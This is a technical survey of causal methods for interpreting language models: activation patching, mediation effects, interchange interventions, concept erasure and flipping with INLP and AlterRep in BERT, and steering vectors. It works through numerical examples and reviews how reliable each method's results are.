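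Let x mean no drug and x′ mean the drug. Let Z_x be the aspirin that a patient would take without the drug and Z_x′ the aspirin they would take with it. For one patient, the two effects are:

- natural direct effect = Y(x′, Z_x) − Y(x, Z_x), the result of giving the drug while keeping the aspirin at the amount the patient would have taken without it;
- natural indirect effect = Y(x, Z_x′) − Y(x, Z_x), the result of withholding the drug but giving the aspirin that the patient would have taken because of it.

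The natural direct and indirect effects each contain one counterfactual inside another. To compute the indirect effect, a doctor would need to know how much aspirin a patient would have taken on the drug, and then see how the same patient fares on that much aspirin without the drug. No trial can provide both for one person on one occasion. In a network, the source run gives the mediator's value, Z_x′. Patching that value into the base run gives Y(x, Z_x′), which is used to measure the natural indirect effect. To measure the direct effect, one runs the source prompt with the mediator kept at its base value.

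Vig and colleagues used this to study gender bias in GPT-2, a 2019 family of language models that are tiny by current standards. Given the prompt "The nurse said that", one model assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect of changing the word was 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure the indirect effect through a given neuron, they kept the word "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word but kept the neuron at its "nurse" value.

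They did this for 2,873 prompts, made by combining 17 sentence templates with 169 occupations. The average total effect was about 112 in the small version of GPT-2 but 0.12 in a network of the same size with random weights, so the bias came from training. The neurons with the strongest indirect effects were mostly in the word embeddings (the model's initial vectors for each token) and the first hidden layer.

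A separate experiment patched attention heads on sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. Patching ten of the 144 heads in the small model had as large an effect as patching all of them, and the first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5.

Each measurement on a single prompt is a counterfactual about that run. The mediators are neurons and heads, and the outcome is a ratio of probabilities, which is computed without sampling. But Vig and colleagues define the model's direct and indirect effects as expectations over prompts, and their main findings are averages. Ten heads match the full effect across the set of sentences as a whole, but other heads may matter more for any one sentence. A mean of ratios can also depend heavily on a few prompts, because the proportional change is very large when the original ratio is close to zero.

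Researchers can use path patching, which Geiger and colleagues also describe, to answer a more specific question: what would the output have been if the change had travelled along one route alone? They let a transplanted activation influence only certain receiving components, and may freeze others at their base values. They then patch the receivers' resulting values into the base run and observe the output.

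### One activation, two directions

The choice of base run can change the result a great deal, as a network with two hidden units shows:

h₁ = x,  h₂ = 2x,  y = h₁ + h₂ + h₁h₂

Let the base input be x = 1 and the source input x = 0.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Source, x = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base with h₂ from source | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Source with h₂ from base | 0 | 2 | 2 |

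Patching h₂ from the source into the base run changes y from 5 to 1, an effect of −4. This means that on the run where x was 1, y would have been 4 lower if h₂ had been 0. Patching h₂ from the base into the source run changes y from 0 to 2, an effect of +2, so on the run where x was 0, y would have been 2 higher if h₂ had been 2. The two effects describe different runs, and they differ in size because the product h₁h₂ makes h₂ matter more when h₁ is 1 than when it is 0.

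*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a 2026 forum post in a series on choosing between candidate circuits, calls these two directions noising and denoising. Noising puts a component's activation from a corrupted run into a clean one, and denoising does the reverse. The post uses noising to test whether a component is necessary and denoising to test whether it is sufficient. If x = 1 is the clean input, noising h₂ removes 80% of the output, while denoising it restores 40%. By these tests, h₂ looks fairly important to the clean run but is far from sufficient to reproduce its output.

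The product also complicates mediation. When x changes from 1 to 0, the total effect on y is −5, and the natural indirect effect through h₂ is −4. Setting x to 0 while keeping h₂ at 2 gives y = 2, so the direct effect is −3. The direct and indirect effects sum to −7, which is 2 larger in size than the total effect, because either change alone removes the product and so both effects include its loss. Vig and colleagues found that the total effect in GPT-2 was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which surprised them because the network is far from linear.

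The term "direct effect" can refer to different comparisons. In the preprint of their paper, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define it as the output of the source run minus the output of the base run with the mediator patched in. In the example this is 0 − 1 = −1, whereas the natural direct effect is −3. Each value is correct under its own definition, so a paper that reports a direct effect should specify which runs it compared.

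### Testing an algorithm with many patches

Researchers also use patches to test hypotheses about the algorithm a network implements. Geiger and colleagues call a patch used this way an interchange intervention, and their preprint proposes treating the term as a synonym for "activation patch". In their theory of causal abstraction, a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network if matching interventions on the two always produce matching results.

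In one example from Geiger and colleagues, a network receives two pairs of shapes, each shape a triangle, a square or a pentagon. It should answer True if both pairs match or neither does, and False if only one matches. The obvious algorithm computes Y₁, whether the first pair matches, and Y₂, whether the second pair matches, then checks whether Y₁ and Y₂ are equal. Geiger and colleagues set the network's weights by hand to follow this algorithm, with four neurons in the first hidden layer representing Y₁ and the other four representing Y₂.

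Suppose the base input is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is False. The source input is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. Only the second pair matches, so the answer is also False. We then patch the four neurons for Y₂ from the source run into the base run. If these neurons encode whether the second pair matches, the network should behave as if both pairs matched and answer True, and it does. This is a demanding test because neither original run gives that answer.

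To score a hypothesis, Geiger and colleagues use interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = E_i[ 1 if the network and the algorithm give the same output under intervention i, 0 otherwise ]

The average runs over a chosen distribution of interventions. Three shapes in four places give 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 pairs of base and source. The handmade network agrees with the algorithm on all of them. Geiger and colleagues report that a trained network can also implement the algorithm, although this isn't apparent from its weights. One first has to find a suitable rotation of the hidden vector, so that the variables correspond to directions in it rather than to individual neurons.

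For each pair, the patched output is a counterfactual about one base run. The score measures how often the algorithm predicts these counterfactuals correctly, so it is evidence about the algorithm. We can't tell from a score of 90% whether the algorithm predicted a particular run correctly, or how much the patch changed that run's logits. Once we have patched that run, we know its result and the score adds nothing. Before then, we can use the score to estimate the probability that the algorithm's prediction is correct, provided that the run resembles those in the test.

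A high score can also be less impressive than it looks. Suppose a network solves the task, and someone looks for Y₂ in neurons that don't affect its output. Patching them never changes the answer, which is what the algorithm predicts whenever the base and source inputs agree on Y₂. A random pair of shapes matches with probability 1/3, so two inputs agree on Y₂ with probability (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9, and the irrelevant neurons would score about 56%.

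Joshi and colleagues place interchange interventions below the counterfactual rung because the procedure tests for a regularity across pairs of inputs and does not perform the three steps for an individual unit. That classification seems right for the score but wrong for the individual patched runs that go into it. Their codebook does put causal scrubbing on the counterfactual rung. Causal scrubbing replaces activations throughout the network with activations from randomly chosen inputs, some of which the hypothesis treats as equivalent to the original, and measures how much of the network's performance remains. This measure is also an average, taken over random replacements as well as prompts.

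### Whether one world is enough

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* questions whether the usual causal framework, Pearl's, suits patching experiments. The post argues that interchange interventions compare two traces of computation, while Pearl's framework operates on a single world. It also objects that structural causal models require researchers to choose their variables in advance, when the meaningful units in a language model are unknown and spread over many neurons.

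The objection about variables is fair, and it is another reason to keep claims about activations separate from claims about concepts. The point about worlds is less convincing. It holds for the do-operator, which describes one altered world, but Pearl's counterfactuals already relate an actual world to an altered one, and Vig and colleagues described their patches using only his nested counterfactuals.

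The post recommends a more general theory from *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026). The theory gives each world its own space of possible outcomes and puts one joint probability distribution over all the worlds. This distribution encodes how much information the worlds share, from none to all of it. In a structural causal model, by contrast, the worlds share all their noise by definition.

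Park and colleagues' theory also covers counterfactuals in which nobody intervenes. In their example, a student skipped a revision class and failed the exam. Asking whether the student would have passed if forced to attend may give a different answer from asking whether they would have passed if observed to attend, because a student who attends by choice may be more diligent. The Eiffel Tower question has the same ambiguity. If we had observed the Colosseum activation at layer 5, the natural explanation would be that the prompt was about the Colosseum, and we would expect the model to output "Rome". A patch sets the activation to that value while the prompt is still about the Eiffel Tower.

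For a patch on one fixed prompt, it makes no difference how much noise the patched and unpatched worlds share. Once the weights, prompts and arithmetic are fixed, every statement about the logits has probability 0 or 1 in each world. Two events A and B are independent, meaning P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), whenever one of them has probability 0 or 1. Statements about the logits in the two worlds are therefore independent even if the worlds share all their noise. Shared noise does matter once a sampler draws the tokens, because the patched run might then produce a different word even if the patch had no effect on the logits.

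## Flipping or erasing a concept inside an activation

The Colosseum patch changes more than location. To test the effect of location alone, a researcher has to find the part of the activation that encodes it and flip or erase only that part. The rerun is as exact as with a patch, but it is harder to know what the edit changed.

Amnesic probing (2020), which erases a concept, and AlterRep (2021), which flips one, shaped this line of work. The original studies used BERT, an early language model that fills in a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. Later research overturned some of their numerical results and narrowed their conclusions.

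### Finding the directions that encode a concept

Both methods begin with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced as a way to remove information such as gender from word vectors. For a concept with two values, it works like this:

1. Collect activations for many words and label each with the concept's value.
2. Train a linear classifier on them. It learns a vector w, and it predicts one value when wᵀh is positive and the other when wᵀh is negative.
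3. Remove the component along w from every activation. If w has length 1, this replaces h with h − (wᵀh)w. The new activations lie in the classifier's nullspace, where wᵀh = 0, so this classifier can no longer tell the two values apart.
4. Train another classifier on what remains, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the commonest value.

Step 3 uses the same formula as erasing the refusal direction, except that a classifier finds the direction. One round is rarely enough, because several directions may each carry some of the information. Each new direction is orthogonal to the earlier ones. Together the directions span the concept subspace, and the nullspace N consists of all vectors orthogonal to them.

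In a test on gender in word vectors, 35 rounds of INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy. INLP therefore removes only the information a linear classifier can detect, and a language model may still use what remains because its layers are nonlinear.

### AlterRep's equations

AlterRep, the method from Ravfogel and colleagues' 2021 paper on relative clauses, splits an activation into its nullspace part and one component for each direction w in the set W that INLP found:

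h = h^N + Σ_w h^w,  where h^w = (wᵀh)w

It then builds two edited activations, h⁻ for the negative value of the concept and h⁺ for the positive value:

h⁻ = h^N + α Σ_w (−1)^SIGN(wᵀh) h^w

h⁺ = h^N + α Σ_w (−1)^(1 − SIGN(wᵀh)) h^w

SIGN(x) is 1 if x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, and α is a positive number that sets the strength. The powers of −1 reverse any component that has the wrong sign and leave the others alone. The same equations are easier to read in this form:

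h⁻ = h^N − α Σ_w |wᵀh| w

h⁺ = h^N + α Σ_w |wᵀh| w

After the edit, every classifier in W predicts the desired class, whatever it predicted before. Erasure is the case α = 0, which leaves only h^N.

Suppose an activation has just two coordinates, h = (3, 1), and INLP finds a single concept direction, w = (1, 0).

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Erasure | (0, 1) |
| Flip to the negative value, α = 1 (exact mirror image) | (−3, 1) |
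| Flip to the negative value, α = 4 | (−12, 1) |
| "Flip" to the positive value, α = 4 | (12, 1) |

The main experiments used α = 4. If the first coordinate naturally ranges from −5 to 5, no text produces −12 or 12. The last row also shows that the edit changes an activation that already had the desired value. Erasure may also produce unnatural activations. If words with the positive value cluster around 3 and the others around −3, no word gives 0.

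### Relative clauses in BERT

In "The skater that the officers love is happy", the verb "is" stands outside the relative clause "that the officers love", so it agrees with "skater". Ravfogel and colleagues hid the verb in sentences like this and compared BERT's probabilities for "is" and "are":

error = P(wrong verb) / (P(wrong verb) + P(right verb))

If BERT uses clause boundaries as English grammar does, encoding the hidden verb as inside the clause should make BERT more likely to have it agree with "officers", which would raise the error, while encoding it as outside should lower the error. Neither edit should affect the error when the two nouns are both singular or both plural, or when the sentence has no relative clause.

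The training sentences for INLP had only past-tense verbs, so that the classifiers couldn't learn singular and plural by accident. They also came in matched sets. The word "book", for example, is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". The team studied BERT-base most closely. They kept eight directions in its 768-dimensional activations and edited the activation at the masked verb in one layer at a time.

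Before any edit, the error averaged about 8% on sentences where the two nouns differed in number. Encoding the verb as inside the clause raised the error by up to 14 points, to about 22%, at layer 7. Encoding the verb as outside the clause lowered the error by at most 2 points, at layer 6, and the error bars overlapped. The error had little room to fall because BERT already gave the right verb the higher probability in 95% of cases. On the sentences BERT originally got wrong, the error fell by up to 16 points. The right verb became more likely than the wrong one in up to 30% of those sentences, depending on how many directions the team edited.

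Only edits in the middle layers, 5 to 8 of 12, had the predicted effects. A linear classifier could tell whether a word was inside or outside a relative clause with over 90% accuracy at every layer, so its accuracy did not show where that information affected the verb. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on the other types, though less strongly, which suggests that BERT partly shares its encoding across types. Edits in ten random subspaces sometimes changed the error slightly, but not in the predicted pattern.

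At α = 4, the error did not change significantly in sentences where grammar predicts no effect. This is evidence against general damage, which should have raised the error there too. The error did begin to rise in these sentences at α = 8, and to a lesser degree at 6. The team suggests this happened because the edited activations had moved too far from natural ones.

BERT computes its probabilities without sampling, so each edited sentence yields a counterfactual about one run, as a patch does. The 14 points are an average, while the 30% is the share of individual runs in which the preferred verb changed. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a philosophical review, takes the experiment as a sign that BERT uses clause boundaries in line with English grammar. It describes such studies as preliminary evidence that language models represent syntactic features, which seems about right.

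### Amnesic probing and its rerun

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to remove properties such as part of speech from BERT's last-layer activations, then measured how well the model predicted words. Since removing any directions might lower accuracy, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In another control, they supplied the true labels for the missing property and retrained the output stage to see whether this restored accuracy.

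In one version of the experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT predicted it correctly 94.1% of the time. Removing coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) lowered accuracy to 61.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 89.7%. Removing information about where phrases begin made no difference, although a classifier could identify the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy. Across the six properties tested, how accurately a classifier could predict a property did not correlate significantly with how much removing it lowered BERT's accuracy.

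When the word was hidden, removing part-of-speech information reduced BERT's accuracy most on small grammatical words. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "say" instead of "of".

The results for syntactic dependencies, such as whether a word is a subject or an object, were much less informative. INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions to erase this information when the word was visible. Accuracy fell to 7%, but removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12%.

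INLP disturbs more of the activation space than it needs to. An alternative, mean projection, finds its directions by subtracting the average activation of all other classes from the average of each class. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the BERT experiment with INLP, mean projection and LEACE, a linear method proven to remove all linear information about the concept. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after each removal, with the word visible. Accuracy before removal was 94.1%. The figures in brackets are for removing the same number of random directions.

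| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, while with the other methods targeted removal always did more. The results therefore still support the claim that BERT relies on these properties, but the original study greatly exaggerated how much. Removing dependency information lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 points with the newer methods, compared with 87 in the original study.

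### When the classifier learns the wrong direction

Even a method that changes an activation only slightly can remove features other than those of the target concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a classifier trained to detect one concept may also use features that correlate with it. This can happen even when the concept's own features would allow perfect accuracy, because using the correlated features can put more distance between the classes.

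Their main illustration involves profession and gender, and it is easy to put numbers on it. Suppose a model decides whether somebody is a doctor from the first coordinate of an activation alone, with positive meaning yes, while the second coordinate encodes gender. The gender classifier should learn the direction (0, 1). Because profession and gender correlate in its training data, it learns (0.6, 0.8) instead. Erasing that direction has these effects on two doctors of different gender:

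- (1, 3) becomes (−0.8, 0.6), and the model no longer classifies this person as a doctor.
- (1, −3) becomes (2.08, −1.56), and the model still does.

The model's accuracy falls, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that it had been using gender. Flipping along the same direction has the same problem, since the exact mirror image of (1, 3) is (−2.6, −1.8), which differs in both coordinates.

Restoring the labels doesn't reveal the error. If someone gives the model each person's gender and retrains its output stage, the model can recover the original first coordinate from what is left and classify both doctors correctly again. The experiment would then pass the control even though its conclusion is false.

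Better data could help, but Joshi and colleagues point out a limit. If sentiment and topic always change together in the texts, for instance, nobody can learn from those texts which part of an activation encodes sentiment alone.

### Three questions about one flip

Suppose a researcher takes the skater sentence and edits the activation at layer 7 so that it encodes the hidden verb as being inside the relative clause. She finds that BERT now favours "are". She might be asking any of three questions.

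Rerunning BERT with this vector shows exactly what it would have predicted, however strange the vector is. The result is about a list of numbers, so it would hold even if those numbers had nothing to do with clauses.

For the rerun to show what BERT would have predicted if it had represented the verb as inside the clause, the edit must have changed all of BERT's encoding of that fact and nothing else. AlterRep guarantees only that eight linear classifiers output the intended label at one layer and one position. The activations at the other words still encode the original sentence, and later layers can use them.

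The question of what BERT would have predicted if the verb had been inside the clause is about a different text, perhaps "The skater that the officers are watching smiled". In that sentence, the words and meaning have changed along with the clause boundary. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) partly connects activation edits to such questions by turning edited activations into the texts that would correspond to them. Any fault in the edit carries over to the text, and whether the writer would have written that text depends on how the original was produced.

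Ravfogel and colleagues' conclusion about BERT's use of clause boundaries depends on answering the question about representation, so the quality of the edit matters a great deal.

### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues measured that quality in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024). They trained separate classifiers, called validation probes, on data they had not used to design the edits. A probe takes an activation and outputs a probability for each value of a property. Let P̂ be the validation probe's probabilities for the target concept after the edit, and let P* be the probabilities that a perfect edit would produce. The distance δ between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities.

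- Completeness measures how fully the edit changed the target concept. For a flip it is C = 1 − δ(P̂, P*), where P* puts all the probability on the new value. For an erasure it is C = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) δ(P̂, P*), where P* spreads the probability evenly over the concept's k values.
- Selectivity measures how little the edit changed another property. It is S = 1 − δ(Q̂, Q) / m, where Q and Q̂ are the probe's probabilities for that property before and after the edit, and m is the largest distance from Q that is possible.
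- Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, R = 2CS / (C + S). It is low whenever either part is low, so an edit that does nothing scores badly despite its perfect selectivity.

The target concept was whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The other property was the grammatical number of a different noun just before the verb, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". The averages are for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable strength. FGSM is a nonlinear method that flips the concept by nudging the activation in the direction that most changes a neural classifier's output. RLACE is a linear method that erases the concept.

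| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Flip | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Flip | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP used the same classifiers here, so the difference in their results comes from what each does with the directions. Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is erasure itself. Changing "boy" to "boys" flips the subject's number, but no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. The probes' training data therefore contained nothing like an erased activation, and their outputs on one may not mean much.

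The scoring may also explain part of the gap. Suppose the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.8 after an edit. The edit's completeness is 0.8 if it is scored as a flip to plural, but only 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4 if it is scored as an erasure, because the probability is 0.3 away from an even split. Overshooting also lowers the completeness of an erasure but not of a flip.

AlterRep worked best at α = 0.1, far below the α = 4 used in the relative clause experiment, although the concept and the layer were different. It was the most reliable method only in layers 10 to 12. The nonlinear flips worked better in layers 1 to 9, which suggests that BERT encodes number less linearly there. If BERT also encodes clause boundaries less linearly in its early layers, poor editing may explain why AlterRep had no effect in them.

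These scores come from one small model and one task, and the selectivity score covers only one other property. Even so, AlterRep's score of 0.72 means its best edit noticeably changed the probe's output for a noun that the edit should not have affected.

### Activations outside the natural range

An edit can satisfy every probe and still produce an activation that no text would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations of one class fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the activation at (r, 0) and the second from the one at (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. The same can happen with every shape except a box aligned with the axes. Grant and colleagues also measured a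 shift away from natural activations for three common methods in real models.

Such a shift is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore it. It is more serious if it switches on a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Their example is a small network with four inputs, a to d, and three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, b − 0.5)

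u₃ = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network assigns an input to class A if the units sum to more than zero, and to class B otherwise. To change B to A, a researcher adds the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the activation.

| Input | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
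| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits succeed, but the one in the fifth row works only through u₃, which is zero on every natural input. Although this run would have given "A" with that vector, the result is no evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

To reduce how far edits shift activations from natural ones, Grant and colleagues added a penalty that pulls edited activations towards the average of natural ones with the same concept values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the shift without making the edits less accurate. They note that a smaller shift doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and they had no general way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones.

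Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues constructed a case in which patching a subspace worked through a dormant pathway, and Wu and colleagues replied by questioning how common such cases are. To study this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed which interventions had depended on them.

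Distance from natural activations was a poor indicator of whether a success depended on a planted pathway. On a task about "he" and "she", successes that did tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine ones. A better test was to force the neurons in later layers back into their natural ranges and measure how much of the decision disappeared. This worked well when a pathway pushed single neurons out of range, but often failed when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

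Optimised edits were especially prone to working through the planted pathways. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to look for directions that give the expected answer when swapped between runs. When Liu and Chen ran it on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81 to 100% of its successes on the "he" and "she" task worked mainly through those pathways.

The results for unmodified models are more reassuring, since at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range. These interventions included adding a class difference at up to five times its normal size, so a large strength like AlterRep's 4 isn't enough to discredit a result. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the real signal, about 30% of the remaining successes on subject–verb agreement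 looked suspicious. The test also rarely caught planted cases in which every neuron stayed within its natural range, detecting at most 2.6% of them.

### Evidence that a model uses a concept

A flip is most convincing when theory predicts the direction of its effect. The relative clause edits pushed BERT towards the wrong verb only where the two nouns differed in number, which general damage would be unlikely to do. This is good evidence that something in those eight directions affects agreement as grammar requires. It is weaker evidence that the directions encode the clause boundary itself and not a correlate of it. The transfer between clause types helps, because a quirk of one construction would probably not carry over to another.

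When accuracy drops after an erasure, something in the removed directions mattered. We can credit the concept only if, at a minimum, removing random directions does less harm and restoring the labels repairs the damage. The example of the doctors shows that even this may not be enough. Erasing a concept also reveals little about how the model uses it, whereas flipping it can show which way it shifts the output.

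A null result is the hardest to interpret. The model may not use the concept, or the edit may have missed a nonlinear part of the concept's encoding. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore advise more caution with negative results than with positive ones. Later layers may also rebuild what an erasure removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible, classifiers on the layers above lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. An average effect of zero can also hide opposite effects on different sentences, as in the coin example, so the individual runs are worth checking.

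A null result applies only to the layer the researchers edited. Removing information about phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer had almost no effect, but removing it from the middle layers made BERT's predictions worse when the word being predicted was hidden.

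## Steering: average effects and effects on single prompts

A patch discards the old activation, and an AlterRep flip forces its concept components to take a chosen sign. Steering adds the same vector v, scaled by a strength α, whatever was there before:

h := h + αv

If one coordinate of the activation is 3 on one prompt and −3 on another, steering by adding 2 gives 5 and −1, while patching in the value 5 from a real run gives 5 on both. The steered activation still depends on the prompt, and the size of the effect may too. A steered activation may not match the activation from any real run, so the worries about unnatural activations apply to steering too.

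Researchers usually compute v from contrasting examples. In contrastive activation addition, a common method, each example has a question x, an answer y⁺ that shows the behaviour and an answer y⁻ that does not. For honesty, the question might be "Is the sky often blue?" and the answers "Yes" and "No". The model reads the question with each answer appended, and the researchers record the activation a at the answer token in one layer. The vector is the mean difference over n examples:

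v = (1/n) Σ [a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)]

The refusal direction is also a difference of means, though its two groups contain different prompts. Since v is an average, it may work much better for some prompts than for others.

### What a mean shift leaves out

Suppose a team tests a vector on 100 multiple-choice prompts and measures how far it moves the gap m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻) on each. All three of these vectors would produce the same headline result:

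| Vector | Shift in m | Mean shift | Prompts moved the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.2 on all 100 prompts | +0.2 | 0 |
| B | +0.5 on 60 prompts, −0.25 on 40 | +0.2 | 40 |
| C | +2.9 on 10 prompts, −0.1 on 90 | +0.2 | 90 |

Vector B shifts 60 prompts by 0.5 in the intended direction and 40 prompts by 0.25 in the wrong direction, so its mean shift over the 100 prompts is (60 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.25) / 100 = +0.2. This mean is an interventional finding because it is the shift to expect on a prompt drawn at random from the same population. The mean cannot be used to identify which prompts moved, or even to put a useful limit on how many moved the wrong way, because a few large gains can outweigh many small losses.

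As with patching, the individual effects are available if the outcome is the logits or the greedy output. The team has already run every prompt with and without the vector to compute the mean, so the gap is one of reporting. (With sampled replies, the team would also have to decide what to do about the random draws.)

A vector can also shift m without changing the model's answer. If m rises from −3 to −2.5, the shift is in the intended direction, but the model still picks y⁻. A full report would therefore give the distribution of shifts and the number of answers that changed in each direction.

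### Prompts that move the wrong way

In 2024, when most papers on steering reported only aggregate results, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual prompts. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour or trait, and two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. They steered with seven multipliers λ, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line to m. The slope of the line, which they call steerability, comes to

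s = Σ λm(λ) / Σ λ² = Σ λm(λ) / 7

This formula is linear in m, so the slope for a dataset is the mean of the slopes for its prompts. A negative slope on a prompt means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect there.

For every behaviour, the slopes varied widely between prompts and some were negative. In several datasets, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the prompts.

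Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues had randomised which option was labelled A and which B, so that v would not simply encode a letter. Even so, the model was easier to steer when the desired answer was B on a dataset about willingness to accept correction, and when it was A on a dataset about self-awareness. Suppose a vector adds 0.25 to m through the behaviour, and its push towards the letter B adds another 0.75 when the desired answer is B but subtracts 0.75 when it is A. The total shift is +1 when the desired answer is B and −0.5 when it is A. Over a balanced test set the letter effect cancels, so the mean shift of +0.25 correctly estimates the behavioural effect, even though the vector lowers m on half of the prompts.

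In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) counted the reversals on 36 datasets of the same kind, with 500 test prompts from each. They used only the Llama model and compared each prompt with and without the vector. About a third of all prompts moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors that often pointed in quite different directions, but all had positive average effects and none was clearly the most reliable.

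Reversals were rarer in datasets where the individual differences a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻) pointed in similar directions. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis based on the same model and datasets, Braun (2026) concludes that a single added vector is often too simple to capture how the model represents a behaviour. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational.

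Later studies cover newer models, but their main results are averages. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six models on 38 datasets. They divided the squared length of v by the total variance of the activations within the two groups. This ratio is high when the groups are compact and far apart, and it correlated at 0.76 with the dataset's slope. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied a model's own output stage to its intermediate activations and checked how often this already gave the right next word. Across 24 pairs of contrasting concepts, the best accuracy at any layer had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest average steering effect in five models. Both measures can help a researcher choose a concept to steer, but they don't identify the prompts on which the vector will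 fail.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) came closer to predicting individual outcomes in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*. They generated 1.42 million steered replies from three small models, using 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many strengths. Another language model counted a reply as a success if it expressed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. Only 11 to 23% of replies succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector. These rates include strengths that were clearly too low or too high, so a vector with a tuned strength would do better. Raising the strength α did not reliably help, because incoherent replies replaced those that ignored the concept. The range of α that worked varied a great deal between concepts and somewhat less between prompts.

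Fan and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the outcome from activations at the first few tokens of a reply. On concepts absent from its training data, it scored about 0.7 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights each kind of outcome equally and has a maximum of 1. The classifier is useful for finding a good steering strength with little compute, but its prediction for any one reply is far from guaranteed to be right.

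### From control to representation

Even a vector that moved every prompt the right way would leave another question open. Joshi and colleagues use steering as a case study of the step from "adding v changes refusal" to "v is the model's refusal variable". The experiment establishes that

p(y | do(h := h + αv)) changes with α,

which makes v a handle for controlling refusal. The stronger claim is that v corresponds to an internal variable through which the model itself decides whether to refuse. But v may mix several concepts, it may exploit a shortcut that the model does not normally use, and other vectors may work equally well.

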